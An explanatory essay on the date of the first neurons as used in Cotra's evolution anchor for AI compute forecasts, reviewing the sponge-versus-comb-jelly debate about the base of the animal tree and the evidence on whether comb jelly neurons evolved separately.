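# When the first neurons evolved, and what the date does to the evolution anchor

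## The evolution anchor and why it needs a date for the first neurons

The evolution anchor is the hypothesis that training an artificial intelligence that could transform the world economy would take about as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans. A neuron is a cell specialised to receive signals and pass them quickly to particular other cells, usually through electrical impulses and synapses (the junctions where one cell signals to the next). Ajeya Cotra set out the anchor in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) as one of six ways to estimate the computation that transformative AI (TAI) would need.

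Adding up the computation since the first neurons requires a date for when they evolved. Cotra chose a date in a few lines, but biologists still disagree about it, and their disagreement involves the animal family tree, the fossil record and the methods for dating both.

### What the report asked

Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, as a draft for comment. She wanted to know when an AI project might first afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model". According to a 2022 summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research institute, she defines this as a single model that, if many copies of it were run, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer depends on how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020 and when that much would become affordable.

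Cotra could use price and spending trends to estimate how much computation would be affordable, but she had no trend to extend for the training requirement. She turned instead to the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, and asked how much computation went into producing it. If producing a brain means one person growing up, its activity from birth to about age 32 comes to roughly 1e24 FLOP. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a computer, and 1e24 means 10 to the power of 24.) The number is far larger if the whole of evolution counts. Cotra's other four anchors start from the brain's processing speed and estimate how much training a model of that power would need.

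The evolution anchor has the highest median of the six, about 1e41 FLOP. That is about 1e18 times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system that Cotra used as her example of the most expensive training run of 2019. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. She put another 10% on the requirement being larger still, in which case her forecast had transformative AI not arriving this century. The anchor is therefore also a soft ceiling, because Cotra thought it about 90% likely that this much computation or less would be enough.

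In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that Cotra's forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seemed plausible. It attributed most of the error to algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year rather than the 30% or so Cotra had expected. By its account, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the anchors contributed little to the error.

### The calculation

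Cotra approximates the computation done over evolution as a product of two numbers:

total computation = (time since the earliest neurons emerged) × (computation by all animals per second)

Cotra started her estimate of the computation per second from a blog post that estimates how many animals of each kind are alive at any moment. Nematodes, a phylum of small worms, number between 1e20 and 1e22. Cotra took 1e21 and assumed that each worm's nervous system performs about 1e4 FLOP/s (FLOP per second), noting that the laboratory nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses. Together the nematodes perform 1e25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform 7e24, which is nearly as much. But humans have numbered in the billions only very recently, while the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. Cotra therefore used the nematode as the "average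 ancestor" for the whole period.

For the time she used 1e16 seconds. The result is 1e16 × 1e25 = 1e41 FLOP.

These figures are rough. Cotra says she spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. A few pages later she uses 3e24 FLOP/s for the same rate, when she remarks that the whole AlphaStar run equals less than one second of evolutionary history. Her final version replaces the single figure with a probability distribution. It allows for uncertainty about the length of the period and about the worms, then spreads the result further with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude.

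### Cotra's argument for the date

Cotra derives the 1e16 seconds from the date when animals diverged from the other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants and fungi). "Virtually all animals have neurons of some form", she writes, so the earliest nervous systems in human evolutionary history probably emerged around that time. She took a date of about 6e8 years ago from TimeTree, an online database of when lineages split. Converted to seconds and rounded down to a power of ten, that gives 1e16.

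The argument's assumptions are easier to see on an evolutionary tree. Biologists write dates on the tree in Ma, meaning million years ago, so Cotra's 6e8 years is 600 Ma and a billion years is 1,000 Ma. Each fork is an ancestral population that split into two lineages. Those lineages are sister groups, which means they are each other's closest relatives.

Humans, insects, snails and worms are all bilaterians, animals with left and right sides. If we trace human ancestry back in time, the bilaterian lineage meets that of the cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish, corals, sea anemones and the small freshwater polyp *Hydra*. Nearly all cnidarians have neurons, and in *Hydra* these form a nerve net, a nervous system that spreads through the body without a brain. The placozoans, flat marine animals about a millimetre across with no neurons or muscles, branched off somewhere near this fork.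 Earlier forks lead to the sponges, which have no neurons, and to the comb jellies, or ctenophores, gelatinous animals that swim with rows of cilia and have neurons and muscles. Biologists dispute which of these two lineages branched off first. Cotra dated a fork earlier than all of these, where the ancestors of animals split from the other eukaryotes.

The crown group of animals consists of the last common ancestor of all living animals and all its descendants. A long time may have passed between the animal lineage's split from other eukaryotes and that ancestor. Relatives that branched off during this time and left no living descendants form the stem group.

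A feature that two animals share is a homology if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and a convergence if their ancestors evolved it separately. The bones in a bat's wing and a human arm are homologous, while the wings of bats and flies are convergent.

### Three assumptions behind 600 million years

Cotra's argument requires the first neurons to have appeared when animals split from other eukaryotes. Her evidence is that nearly all animals have neurons, but that proportion is weak evidence of when neurons evolved. The position of the exceptions on the evolutionary tree matters more. Sponges and placozoans, which lack neurons, are a small minority of animals, but both lineages branched off early. If sponges branched off before neurons existed, the first neurons are younger than the last common ancestor of living animals. Even if every living animal had neurons inherited from a single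 origin, this would only show that their last common ancestor had them. The lineage leading to that ancestor could still have gone without neurons for a very long time after splitting from other eukaryotes. The split that Cotra dated therefore gives a maximum age for animal neurons, not an estimate of their age.

Her description of the first animals with neurons does not fit the date well. She calls them "tiny jellyfish-like creatures" and links the phrase to an encyclopedia article on cnidarians. Cnidarians are a later branch of the tree, so such an animal would have lived some time after the split she looked up.

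The argument also depends on neurons having evolved only once. Shulman states this assumption in a set of slides on observer selection effects and AI, where he notes that nervous systems have a "shared ancient origin". Cotra doesn't state it, but her step from "nearly all animals have neurons" to "the ancestor of animals had neurons" works only if the neurons of different animals are homologous. If the neurons of comb jellies and humans turn out to have evolved independently, the wide spread of neurons among living animals would no longer show that their common ancestor had any.

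Finally, the date in the database has to be right. TimeTree draws on published studies, many of which use a molecular clock. This method dates the splits between lineages from their genetic differences, using fossils to set the rate of genetic change. Studies that choose different fossils or models of the rate reach different dates. Cotra took one figure without an error range, though her probability distribution leaves room for a longer or shorter period.

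These weaknesses could partly cancel. If neurons evolved long after the split, using the split's date makes the estimate too early. If the database put the split too late, that error makes the estimate too late. A start date of 600 Ma could therefore be about right even though the argument for it fails.

### How a billion years entered the literature

On the page after the TimeTree figure, Cotra multiplies to get her total and refers to "the ~1 billion years of evolutionary history". Earlier writing on AI and evolution had used the same number, but not originally as an age for neurons.

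In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Shane Legg (2008) argued that programmers who evolve an artificial intelligence on a computer could skip most of what nature had to do. He wrote that simple cellular life began about 4 billion years ago and took some 3 billion years to become multicellular, a stage programmers can avoid by giving the agent a virtual body. That leaves about a billion years for everything afterwards, but Legg's passage on evolution gives no date for neurons or nervous systems.

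Four years later, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) focused the argument more on brains in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They wrote that one might hold that the design of nervous systems contains the main lessons for AI, and dated the origin of these systems to "less than a billion years ago". A footnote credits Legg with this reason for thinking that humans could repeat evolution's progress with fewer resources, but does not clearly credit him with the date.

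Shulman and Bostrom then calculated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate 1e25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, a billion times faster than life. With the most detailed neuron models they considered, which need around 1e10 FLOP/s per neuron, the answer is 1e25 × 1e10 × 1e9 = 1e44 FLOP/s. This is the top of their range, which starts at 1e31. (These are speeds for a one-year run, so they are not directly comparable with Cotra's total of 1e41 FLOP.) They chose a billion years as a generous upper limit, remarking that it is longer than nervous systems as we know them have existed.

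In Cotra's report, the billion years is no longer a limit. Her section on the evolution anchor cites neither Legg nor Shulman and Bostrom, so there is no sign she took the number from them. She may instead have rounded 600 million years to the nearest power of ten.

Later summaries dropped the 600 million figure. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists among Cotra's parameters that the first neurons developed "about 1E9 years ago, or 1E16 seconds". This turns a loose figure for the length of evolution into a date for the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt also collected the published criticisms of the anchor and their likely effects, and none of the criticisms is about this date. Critics object that the anchor leaves out the compute needed to simulate an environment, that evolution may have been lucky (which could change the estimate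 by up to six orders of magnitude), and that evolution is an inefficient way to search.

Epoch AI's summary counts computation "since the first neurons" but gives no date. Astral Codex Ten, paraphrasing another critic, refers to "500 million years of multicellular evolution" and puts the anchor at 10^45 FLOP, whereas Cotra has 10^41. In Ahuja and Schmidt's table, 10^45 is a different estimate, which Ege Erdil derived from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun.

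The count could arguably start before neurons. In their footnote, Shulman and Bostrom mention Baum, who argued in 2004 that some developments relevant to AI came earlier, with the organisation of the genome itself. Cotra concedes that a fuller estimate might have to include the evolution of the precursors of true neurons. She did not try to correct for this, but omissions like it are partly why she left her distribution centred on 1e41 even though she saw ways to improve on evolution.

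### Whose first neurons?

"The first neurons" can mean the first in any animal, or the first in the ancestors of humans. Cotra's wording supports both readings.

Cotra's definition of the hypothesis covers "all animal brains" and starts with "the earliest animals with neurons", whichever animals those were. Her count of animals fits this reading, since today's nematodes are distant cousins of humans, not their ancestors. Epoch AI also understood her this way and describes the anchor as including neurons from many different branches of the evolutionary tree. But when Cotra argues for the date, she looks for the earliest nervous systems "in human evolutionary history", and she calls the 1e21 worm-like animals "our ancestors".

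The anchor's purpose seems to favour using the human lineage, at least for the start date. The hypothesis treats evolution as a long search that ended in the human brain, and a search for better nervous systems could begin only when the lineage had a nervous system to improve. But the anchor counts every neuron in every branch, including branches that did not lead to humans. It would be odd to count nematodes and leave out an early comb jelly.

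The choice between the two readings matters only if neurons evolved more than once. If they evolved once, the first animals with neurons were ancestors of humans, and both readings give the same date. If they evolved more than once, the dates differ only if another lineage had neurons before the ancestors of humans did. Comb jellies are the main candidates. If they evolved neurons separately and earlier, the count for all animals would start with them, before the count for the human lineage.

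## Which animals branched off first, and how many times neurons arose

Biologists mostly agree that placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians are more closely related to one another than to sponges or comb jellies. They disagree about whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first. In the comb-jelly-sister tree, comb jellies branched off first and sponges second, and the sponge-sister tree reverses that order.

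The order matters because comb jellies have neurons and sponges do not. If sponges branched off first, neurons could have evolved just once, after that split. If comb jellies branched off first, either the ancestors of sponges had neurons and lost them, or comb jellies evolved neurons separately from cnidarians and bilaterians.

### Counting gains and losses

Biologists often compare possible evolutionary histories by counting the changes each one requires and preferring the one with the fewest, a principle called parsimony. For neurons, a change is either a gain, when a lineage evolves them, or a loss.

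Suppose that placozoans branched off before cnidarians and bilaterians split. If comb jellies branched off first, a single origin of neurons requires three changes, with a gain in the ancestors of all living animals and losses in sponges and placozoans. Two origins require only two changes, a gain in comb jellies and another in the shared ancestors of cnidarians and bilaterians. If sponges branched off first, both explanations require two changes, because a single origin then requires one gain and only one loss, in placozoans.

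This assumes a gain is as likely as a loss, which is probably wrong. A neuron needs many parts that work together, and such a system is usually easier to lose than to build. Suppose one gain counts as much as *g* losses. If comb jellies branched off first, one origin counts as *g* + 2 losses and two origins count as 2*g*, so a single origin is the better explanation if *g* exceeds 2. If sponges branched off first, the totals are *g* + 1 and 2*g*, so a single origin is better if *g* exceeds 1.

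Some invented probabilities show how much this can matter. Suppose a lineage has a 1 in 10 chance of losing its neurons and a 1 in 1,000 chance of evolving them. If comb jellies branched off first, one origin has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and two origins 1 in a million, so one origin is ten times as likely. If sponges branched off first, one origin is a hundred times as likely as two. But if the chance of evolving neurons is 1 in 20, two origins are five times as likely as one with comb jellies first, while one origin is twice as likely as two with sponges first.

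Nobody knows the true value of *g*, which depends partly on what the first animals already had. *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* (Jékely, Paps and Nielsen, 2015) points out that sponges and placozoans have several of the genes that other animals use in their neurons, including genes for making chemical messengers. An ancestor without neurons may therefore have had many of their parts, which would make it easier for neurons to evolve twice.

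The position of placozoans also affects the count. *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) cites the team's earlier chromosome evidence that placozoans are the sister group of cnidarians. If so, placozoans descend from the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians. If that ancestor had neurons, placozoans must have lost them, which adds a loss to both of the two-origin histories. With comb jellies first, the single-origin and two-origin histories then need three changes each, so any *g* above 1 favours a single origin. With sponges first, a single origin needs fewer changes whatever the value of *g*.

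| Tree | Origins of neurons | Changes if placozoans branched off before the cnidarian–bilaterian split | Changes if placozoans are closest to cnidarians | When neurons arose in the human line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comb-jelly-sister | One | 1 gain, 2 losses | 1 gain, 2 losses | After animals split from their single-celled relatives, before comb jellies branched off |
| Comb-jelly-sister | Two | 2 gains | 2 gains, 1 loss | After sponges branched off, before cnidarians and bilaterians split |
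| Sponge-sister | One | 1 gain, 1 loss | 1 gain, 1 loss | After sponges branched off, before comb jellies did |
| Sponge-sister | Two | 2 gains | 2 gains, 1 loss | After comb jellies branched off, before cnidarians and bilaterians split |

### What the tree can say about the date

If neurons arose twice, whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first hardly affects when the human line acquired them. Either way, the human line acquired neurons after both groups had branched off and before cnidarians and bilaterians split. Comb jellies could have evolved their own neurons at any time after branching off.

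The branching order matters more if neurons arose only once. If sponges branched off first, neurons arose between the first two splits in the animal tree. That interval may have lasted less than five million years, according to researchers in Scientific American's *What were the first animals?*, a news article first published in *Nature* in January 2026. If comb jellies branched off first, neurons arose after the animal lineage split from the choanoflagellates, the single-celled organisms that are probably animals' closest living relatives, and no later than the last common ancestor of living animals.

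Neither tree settles how many times neurons arose. *Nature*'s article treats separate origins mainly as a puzzle that arises if comb jellies branched off first, but *Independent origins of neurons and synapses* notes that either tree is compatible with one origin or several. *Alternative neural systems* favours separate origins whichever lineage branched off first, because comb jelly nervous systems are built so differently. The tree still affects how likely a single origin is, because a single origin requires sponges to have lost neurons only if comb jellies branched off first.

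The order of branching also doesn't show what the first animals looked like, because comb jellies and sponges have both been changing for as long as our own lineage has. Schultz and colleagues warn against concluding that the common ancestor resembled whichever of the two branched off first.

### The reversals in the sequence evidence

Throughout the twentieth century, zoologists assumed that sponges had branched off first. Sponges lack muscles, nerves and a gut, and it seemed natural that these had evolved after sponges branched off. In 2008 Casey Dunn and colleagues tested the animal tree by comparing 150 genes across 77 species (Spang and Pisani, 2026, *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*). Their study was the first of its kind to include comb jelly data, and it placed comb jellies as the first branch. Dunn told Scientific American that his team had not expected any result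 other than sponges.

Other groups soon disputed the result. Philippe and colleagues put sponges back at the base in 2009 with a different dataset. Pick, Philippe and colleagues (2010) argued in *Improved Phylogenomic Taxon Sampling Noticeably Affects Nonbilaterian Relationships* that the 2008 tree was an artefact of insufficient sampling. Analyses of the first two comb jelly genomes, in 2013 and 2014, again supported comb jellies as the first branch. Pisani and colleagues reanalysed the genomic data in *Genomic data do not support comb jellies as the sister group* (2015) and found no convincing support for that conclusion. *A Large and Consistent Phylogenomic Dataset Supports Sponges as the Sister Group* followed in 2017, but the disagreement continued.

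The way these trees are built helps explain how competent researchers could keep reaching opposite answers. Researchers line up the same protein from many species and record which amino acid each species has at each position. Software then searches for the tree that best explains the pattern, given a model of how proteins change. Only changes that occurred between the first two splits can show directly which lineage branched off first. If those splits were a few million years apart, few such changes occurred, and hundreds of millions of years of later changes have overwritten many of them.

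With so little signal, a small bias can decide the result, and the one that worries researchers most is long-branch attraction. Two lineages that have each changed a lot will sometimes arrive at the same amino acid by chance. A model that underestimates how often this happens will treat these matches as evidence of common ancestry and place the two lineages too close together. To find the base of the animal tree, researchers have to include an outgroup of non-animal species. A long stretch of evolution separates the outgroup from every animal, so a fast-changing animal lineage tends to be placed next to it, at the base of the tree.

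Comb jellies are particularly prone to this. Jékely and colleagues note that comb jelly proteins have changed relatively fast and that all living comb jellies may share an ancestor as recent as 66 Ma. If so, a very long branch leads to that ancestor, with no surviving side branches to help researchers work out when each change happened. Sequencing more comb jellies may not help much, since the species in the two genome studies already covered the group's known diversity.

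At many positions, a protein works with only a few of the twenty amino acids, which makes chance matches there much more common. Lineages can also differ in their mix of amino acids, and a model that ignores this may group lineages because their mixes are similar. More complex models allow for such differences, but they are slow to run and sometimes fail to converge on an answer.

In the 2013 genome study, some analyses had not settled after months of computing. Jékely and colleagues report that when some of the same researchers later removed the problematic species and used closer outgroups, the analyses did settle, and they put sponges first. Jékely's group took this as a sign that the comb jelly result was an artefact. Their argument has some force because distant outgroups would make long-branch attraction worse, but it isn't decisive, since removing species and changing models can also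 introduce errors. Antonis Rokas and colleagues found in 2021 that the answer can depend on the outgroup and on assumptions about how sequences evolve.

Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, writes that, very broadly, complex models have tended to favour sponges as the first branch and large datasets have tended to favour comb jellies. Spang and Pisani go further and say that researchers could make every new dataset support either tree, depending on their choice of species and model. Pisani has long argued for sponges, so this criticism comes from within the debate. Because the result depends on these choices, counting the papers on each side would tell us little.

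### Fused chromosomes

Schultz and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by looking at which genes share a chromosome instead of comparing the genes' sequences. Genes often change places along a chromosome but seldom move to a different one. Animals that carry a large exchange between chromosomes tend to be less fertile, so few such exchanges spread through a population. By one estimate, about 1% of an animal's genes move to another chromosome every 40 million years.

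The team assembled new chromosome-scale genomes for a comb jelly, two sponges and three single-celled relatives of animals. They then looked for groups of genes that had stayed together on one chromosome in several animals and in at least one of the single-celled relatives, and found 31. In seven cases, two groups were on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in a single-celled relative but shared a chromosome in sponges, cnidarians and bilaterians.

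The simplest explanation is that the groups were separate in the first animals and that their chromosomes fused after comb jellies branched off. This argument depends on the single-celled relatives, because without them one could equally suppose that the groups began together and split in comb jellies.

A fusion on its own is weak evidence, because a fused chromosome can break apart again at the join. But in four of the seven cases, the genes from the two old chromosomes had also mixed in sponges, cnidarians and bilaterians. Genes mix through inversions, in which a stretch of chromosome flips end to end, and this mixing is very hard to undo. For example, ten genes from each of two old chromosomes can be arranged in a row in 184,756 ways, counting only which chromosome each gene came from. Only two of those arrangements keep the two sets separate, so random reshuffling would produce one about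 once in 92,000 arrangements. The chromosome would then have to break exactly between the two sets.

If sponges branched off first, comb jellies must have undone all four of these fusions, or sponges must have made the same fusions independently of cnidarians and bilaterians. Schultz and colleagues considered both possibilities too unlikely to accept. If sponges branched off first, one might also hope to find fusions that comb jellies share with cnidarians and bilaterians but not with sponges, and they found none. When they shuffled the comb jelly genome a hundred million times, no shuffled version gave a comparable signal.

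The argument depends on the groups of genes being real remnants of ancient chromosomes. Some groups contain as few as five genes, and genes can end up on the same chromosome by chance. In December 2025, Copley argued that the test for ruling out chance was too lenient. The original team had shuffled each species' genes independently and checked how often groups of a given size appeared. But sponges and jellyfish inherited much of their gene arrangement from a common ancestor. Shuffling them separately destroys that resemblance, so shared groups appear less often in the shuffled data than they should.

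He demonstrated the problem with a made-up species. He started with a sponge and a sea anemone, then added an exact copy of the anemone's gene locations under new chromosome names. The copy contained no new information about evolution, so it should not have affected the statistics. But when he shuffled all three species, large shared groups appeared by chance much less often, which would have made any real group seem more significant. When he shuffled only the sponge, the copy had no effect.

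Copley therefore kept the matching animal chromosomes together and tested whether they shared more genes with a single-celled relative's chromosome than expected by chance. One combination of comb jelly, sponge and jellyfish chromosomes had 27 genes in the comparison, and 15 of these were on the same chromosome in *Capsaspora*, a single-celled amoeba. That chromosome held 182 of the 1,874 genes, so only two or three matches would be expected by chance. The probability of 15 or more is about 2 in a billion before correcting for the number of tests. This group is clearly real, but the evidence for others was weaker.

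A fusion counts as evidence only if both of the groups that fused pass. With his preferred method, three of the seven fusions qualify. Two of these, labelled A1a and G by the original team, pass with both *Capsaspora* and the choanoflagellate *Salpingoeca*. Neither shows substantial mixing in sponges, so both are the kind of fusion that can be reversed. In glass sponges, which the original team left out of the main analysis because their chromosomes are heavily rearranged, the two A1a groups are mostly on separate chromosomes. The third fusion, N, is the only one of the four mixed fusions to pass, and it passes only with the choanoflagellate.

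This seriously weakens the claim that chromosomes had settled the question, because most of the supposedly irreversible evidence fails the stricter test. The three remaining fusions still favour comb jellies, though, and Copley offers none that favour sponges. He also shows that the tests miss some real groups. In two cases, a pair of neighbouring genes in *Capsaspora* has stayed together in sponges, jellyfish and bilaterians, and on one chromosome in comb jellies, but neither pair reaches statistical significance. More fusions could therefore have gone unnoticed, and some might favour sponges.

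Darrin Schultz told Scientific American that he stands by his study. In August 2026 his team published a much larger survey of animal chromosomes, *Topological mixing and irreversibility in animal chromosome evolution* (Schultz, Blümel and colleagues, 2026), covering 5,821 genomes from 4,454 species. The team still describes mixing as statistically irreversible, but it also found that each of the 406 possible pairs of 29 ancient linkage groups had fused somewhere in the animal kingdom. Any particular fusion could therefore happen more than once, although it would still be a considerable coincidence if sponges and the ancestors of cnidarians and bilaterians had independently undergone the same several fusions.

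The survey also found very little chromosome conservation between animals and their single-celled relatives, and the dispute is about that comparison. A closer outgroup would help, but choanoflagellates are already thought to be animals' closest living relatives. Better genomes from more of these single-celled relatives might still recover some gene groups that are scattered in *Capsaspora* and *Salpingoeca*.

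### The retracted sponge study

A month before Copley's objection appeared, the sequence evidence had seemed to shift firmly towards sponges branching off first. Steenwyk and King (2025) published *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree* in *Science* on 13 November. To reduce the influence of any one choice of data or method, they built new datasets, added ten published ones and ran 785 tests of the two trees.

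Researchers commonly combine many genes in such a test either by joining them end to end and analysing them as one long sequence, or by building a tree for each gene and finding the species tree that best fits them all. Steenwyk and King used both approaches together to pick out genes that gave a consistent answer. They reported that all 490 statistically significant tests favoured sponges and that the other 295 tests were inconclusive. They still wrote that the debate was far from settled, and researchers on both sides praised their caution.

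Dunn, who had started the dispute in 2008, thought the analysis was flawed. He corresponded with the authors and tried to reproduce their work. At the end of December, he and several colleagues sent *Science* a letter about technical errors in the paper. On 9 January 2026, the authors wrote that they intended to retract it. "We definitely screwed up," King told *Scientific American*. She regretted not posting the study as a preprint, which might have exposed the errors sooner, but she had feared unfair criticism because the debate was so entrenched.

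*Science* retracted the paper on 5 February. *Retraction of Research Article*, a notice by the journal's editor-in-chief (Thorp, 2026), describes two errors. The datasets contained unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies, which biased one of the scores used to compare the trees. The authors had also merged some forks in their trees into single points with several branches, which their software did not handle properly. They agreed that the results were no longer reliable and asked for the retraction.

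The 490 tests therefore give no support to the sponge-sister tree. The retraction isn't evidence that comb jellies branched off first, either, since a faulty analysis can reach a correct conclusion. Dunn says the corrected data strongly support the comb-jelly-sister tree. Confirmation by another group would strengthen that claim, but this kind of data has supported both trees before.

Spang and Pisani, writing the same month as the retraction, accepted the criticisms of both the chromosome study and the sponge study and called the debate far from closed. That seems right, but the sponge side has lost its largest recent analysis, while the comb jelly side still has three of its seven chromosome fusions. Schultz and colleagues also cite a pair of gene duplications that sponges, placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians share but comb jellies lack. Comb jellies could have lost these duplications,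 so they add only a little support. On balance, the evidence leans towards comb jellies having branched off first, but not strongly enough to rule out sponges.

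## Comb jelly nervous systems and whether they evolved separately

The animal tree does not settle whether neurons evolved once or twice, so biologists have also compared the nervous systems of comb jellies directly with those of other animals.

### The layout of the nervous system

A comb jelly consists mostly of jelly, with a thin layer of cells on the outside and another lining the gut. Rows of comb plates run along the body, and each plate is a bundle of cilia that beat together like a paddle. Muscle cells in the jelly bend the body and open the mouth.

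Comb jellies have a nerve net beneath the skin, a mesh of thin fibres that form polygons. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) reports that in *Pleurobrachia* the polygons are the same size and shape in small animals as in large ones. Other neurons lie in the body's jelly, nerves run along the tentacles, and sensory cells are spread across the whole body. Neurons form synapses on muscles, ciliated cells, light-producing cells and the sticky cells that catch prey. In *Beroe*, large nerve fibres at the lips connect to both the muscle and the adhesive tissue there, which lets the animal open its mouth quickly to seize prey.

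The aboral organ, at the end opposite the mouth, senses gravity. Inside it, a small weight rests on four bundles of long cilia that belong to cells called balancers. When the animal tilts, the load on each bundle changes and the cilia beat faster or slower. The change in beating travels along grooves lined with cilia to the comb rows, and the animal turns.

### The fused nerve net

In the late nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi thought neurons formed one continuous network, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal thought each was a separate cell in contact with others. In the 1950s, electron microscopes revealed the narrow gap between neurons at a synapse, which seemed to prove Cajal right.

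Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, found an exception. They studied the comb jelly *Mnemiopsis leidyi* one day after hatching, when it is a tiny free-swimming predator that will be able to reproduce within days. They froze whole animals under high pressure to preserve the finest structures, imaged the tissue layer by layer with an electron microscope, and traced each cell through the images to rebuild it in three dimensions.

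The reconstruction included five neurons of the nerve net, six neurons in the jelly and 22 probable sensory cells. The neurites (thin extensions) of all five net neurons joined to form a syncytium, a structure enclosed by a single unbroken membrane. The team found no chemical synapses between these neurons and no gap junctions, the channels through which cells can pass electrical signals directly. They did see gap junctions in the comb plates, so the method could detect them. Smaller reconstructions from two other animals gave the same result.

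A dye experiment supported this finding. The team injected one cell of a two-cell embryo with a dye that spreads along membranes. Outside the nerve net, the dye marked only one half of the young animal's body, as expected if it stays within the descendants of the injected cell. But it marked the nerve net's cell bodies in both halves, which suggests that it had spread along a continuous membrane.

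Ordinary synapses do occur elsewhere. Some sensory cells form synapses on the nerve net, and the net forms synapses on the cells that carry the comb plates. A signal can therefore enter the net through one synapse and leave through another without crossing another in between. Other sensory cells connect directly to the comb plates, to neurons in the jelly or to one another. The neurons in the jelly also touch the net, but the images show no synapse at these contacts.

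Researchers do not yet know how signals cross the net. Its neurons have the ion channels that electrical impulses require, but their neurites look like strings of beads, and the narrow parts between the beads would resist an electrical current. Burkhardt's team suggests that the net also releases peptides (short chains of amino acids) from many points along its length. They caution that they examined only very young animals of one species, so the fused net could be limited to young animals.

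A second reconstruction shows that neurons can be fused and still form many synapses. Jokura, Jasek and colleagues (2026), in *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*, traced 1,011 cells in and around the aboral organ of a five-day-old *Mnemiopsis*. They found three fused neurons of a new kind, each with several nuclei. The largest reaches all four balancer bundles, and the other two reach two bundles each. Together these neurons have 352 sites where they signal across synapses to balancers, one another and other cells in the organ.

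High-speed video of live animals fits this wiring. Two bundles that share one of the smaller neurons stop beating at almost the same moment, while bundles with different small neurons can stop up to 2.16 seconds apart. All four bundles start again nearly together, perhaps because the largest neuron reaches them all. The balancers form no synapses onto these neurons, so Jokura and colleagues think the neurons coordinate the cilia rather than simply relaying signals from a sensor to a muscle. They have not yet tested this by disabling the neurons.

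Jokura and colleagues found no synapses on the few skin-net neurons at the edge of their images. This need not conflict with the 2023 study, because the images covered little beyond the aboral organ and there could be synapses elsewhere. The team is also unsure how the two nets are related. In one-day-old animals they seem continuous, but in the five-day-old animal they looked separate. The difference could be due to growth or to the difficulty of tracing such thin fibres.

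### The case for a separate origin

Leonid Moroz, a neuroscientist at the University of Florida, is the main advocate of the view that comb jellies evolved neurons separately from other animals. Much of his evidence comes from the first two comb jelly genomes. Joseph Ryan and colleagues published the *Mnemiopsis* genome in 2013, and Moroz's team published the *Pleurobrachia* genome in 2014.

Moroz (2023), in *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, relies mainly on chemical evidence. Comb jellies do not seem to make acetylcholine, serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline, adrenaline or histamine, all classical transmitters that carry signals between neurons in humans and many other animals. Their genomes lack genes for the enzymes that make these transmitters, chemical analysis did not detect the transmitters, and adding them to the water had no noticeable effect on behaviour. Comb jellies do have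 several dozen signalling peptides, but almost none have recognisable relatives in other animals.

Moroz also points out that comb jellies have fewer of the genes that bilaterians use to develop neurons and build synapses, and that the genes controlling their development are active in unusual patterns. Their synapses have a distinctive structure, with a layer of vesicles (small packets of transmitter) next to the cell membrane, then a membrane compartment, then a mitochondrion. He concludes that comb jelly neurons are not homologous to those of cnidarians and bilaterians.

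### Missing transmitters

The absence of classical transmitters in comb jellies is well supported, but it does little to distinguish them from cnidarians. Burkhardt and Jékely (2021), in *Evolution of Synapses and Neurotransmitter Systems*, conclude that acetylcholine, serotonin, dopamine and their relatives probably became transmitters only in the ancestors of bilaterians. Chemists have detected serotonin and dopamine in *Hydra* and a sea anemone, but there is little evidence that cnidarian neurons use them to signal. Moroz agrees that these transmitters evolved in the bilaterian lineage. If lacking them showed that comb jelly neurons evolved separately from ours, it would show the same for cnidarian neurons.

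In *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons*, Moroz and Romanova (2023) suggest that neurons may have arisen three times, in comb jellies, cnidarians and bilaterians. This keeps the argument consistent, but it assumes that transmitters are a reliable guide to a neuron's ancestry. Moroz and Romanova also give reasons to doubt that assumption. Neurons can change transmitters as an animal develops, and lineages can change them over evolutionary time. In arthropods, for example, glutamate is found mainly in motor neurons, while in molluscs and vertebrates it is found mostly in sensory neurons and interneurons.

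Comb jellies share some transmitters with other animals, apparently including glutamate and glycine, which Burkhardt and Jékely consider the best candidates for the first transmitters. This doesn't show that their neurons have a common origin, because some sponges and choanoflagellates have genes for the same family of glutamate receptors but no neurons.

### Missing genes and unfamiliar peptides

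If comb jellies lack a gene, either their ancestors never had it or they lost it. They lost at least some genes for electrical signalling. Bilaterians typically have three types of voltage-gated calcium channel, which let calcium into a cell when its voltage changes. The last common ancestor of living animals had all three, according to *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* (Bobkov, Vargas and colleagues, 2026). Comb jellies have kept only one, so anyone who compared only comb jellies and humans might have concluded that the other two evolved later.

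Comb jellies may lack a gene because they lost it or because their ancestors never had it, and which is more likely can depend on which animal group branched off first. Burkhardt and Jékely write that comb jellies seem to have lost most of the genes for using GABA, a transmitter found in sponges, placozoans and cnidarians. They assumed that sponges branched off first, in which case an ancestor of comb jellies probably had these genes. If comb jellies branched off first, some of the genes could have arisen in other animals after the split.

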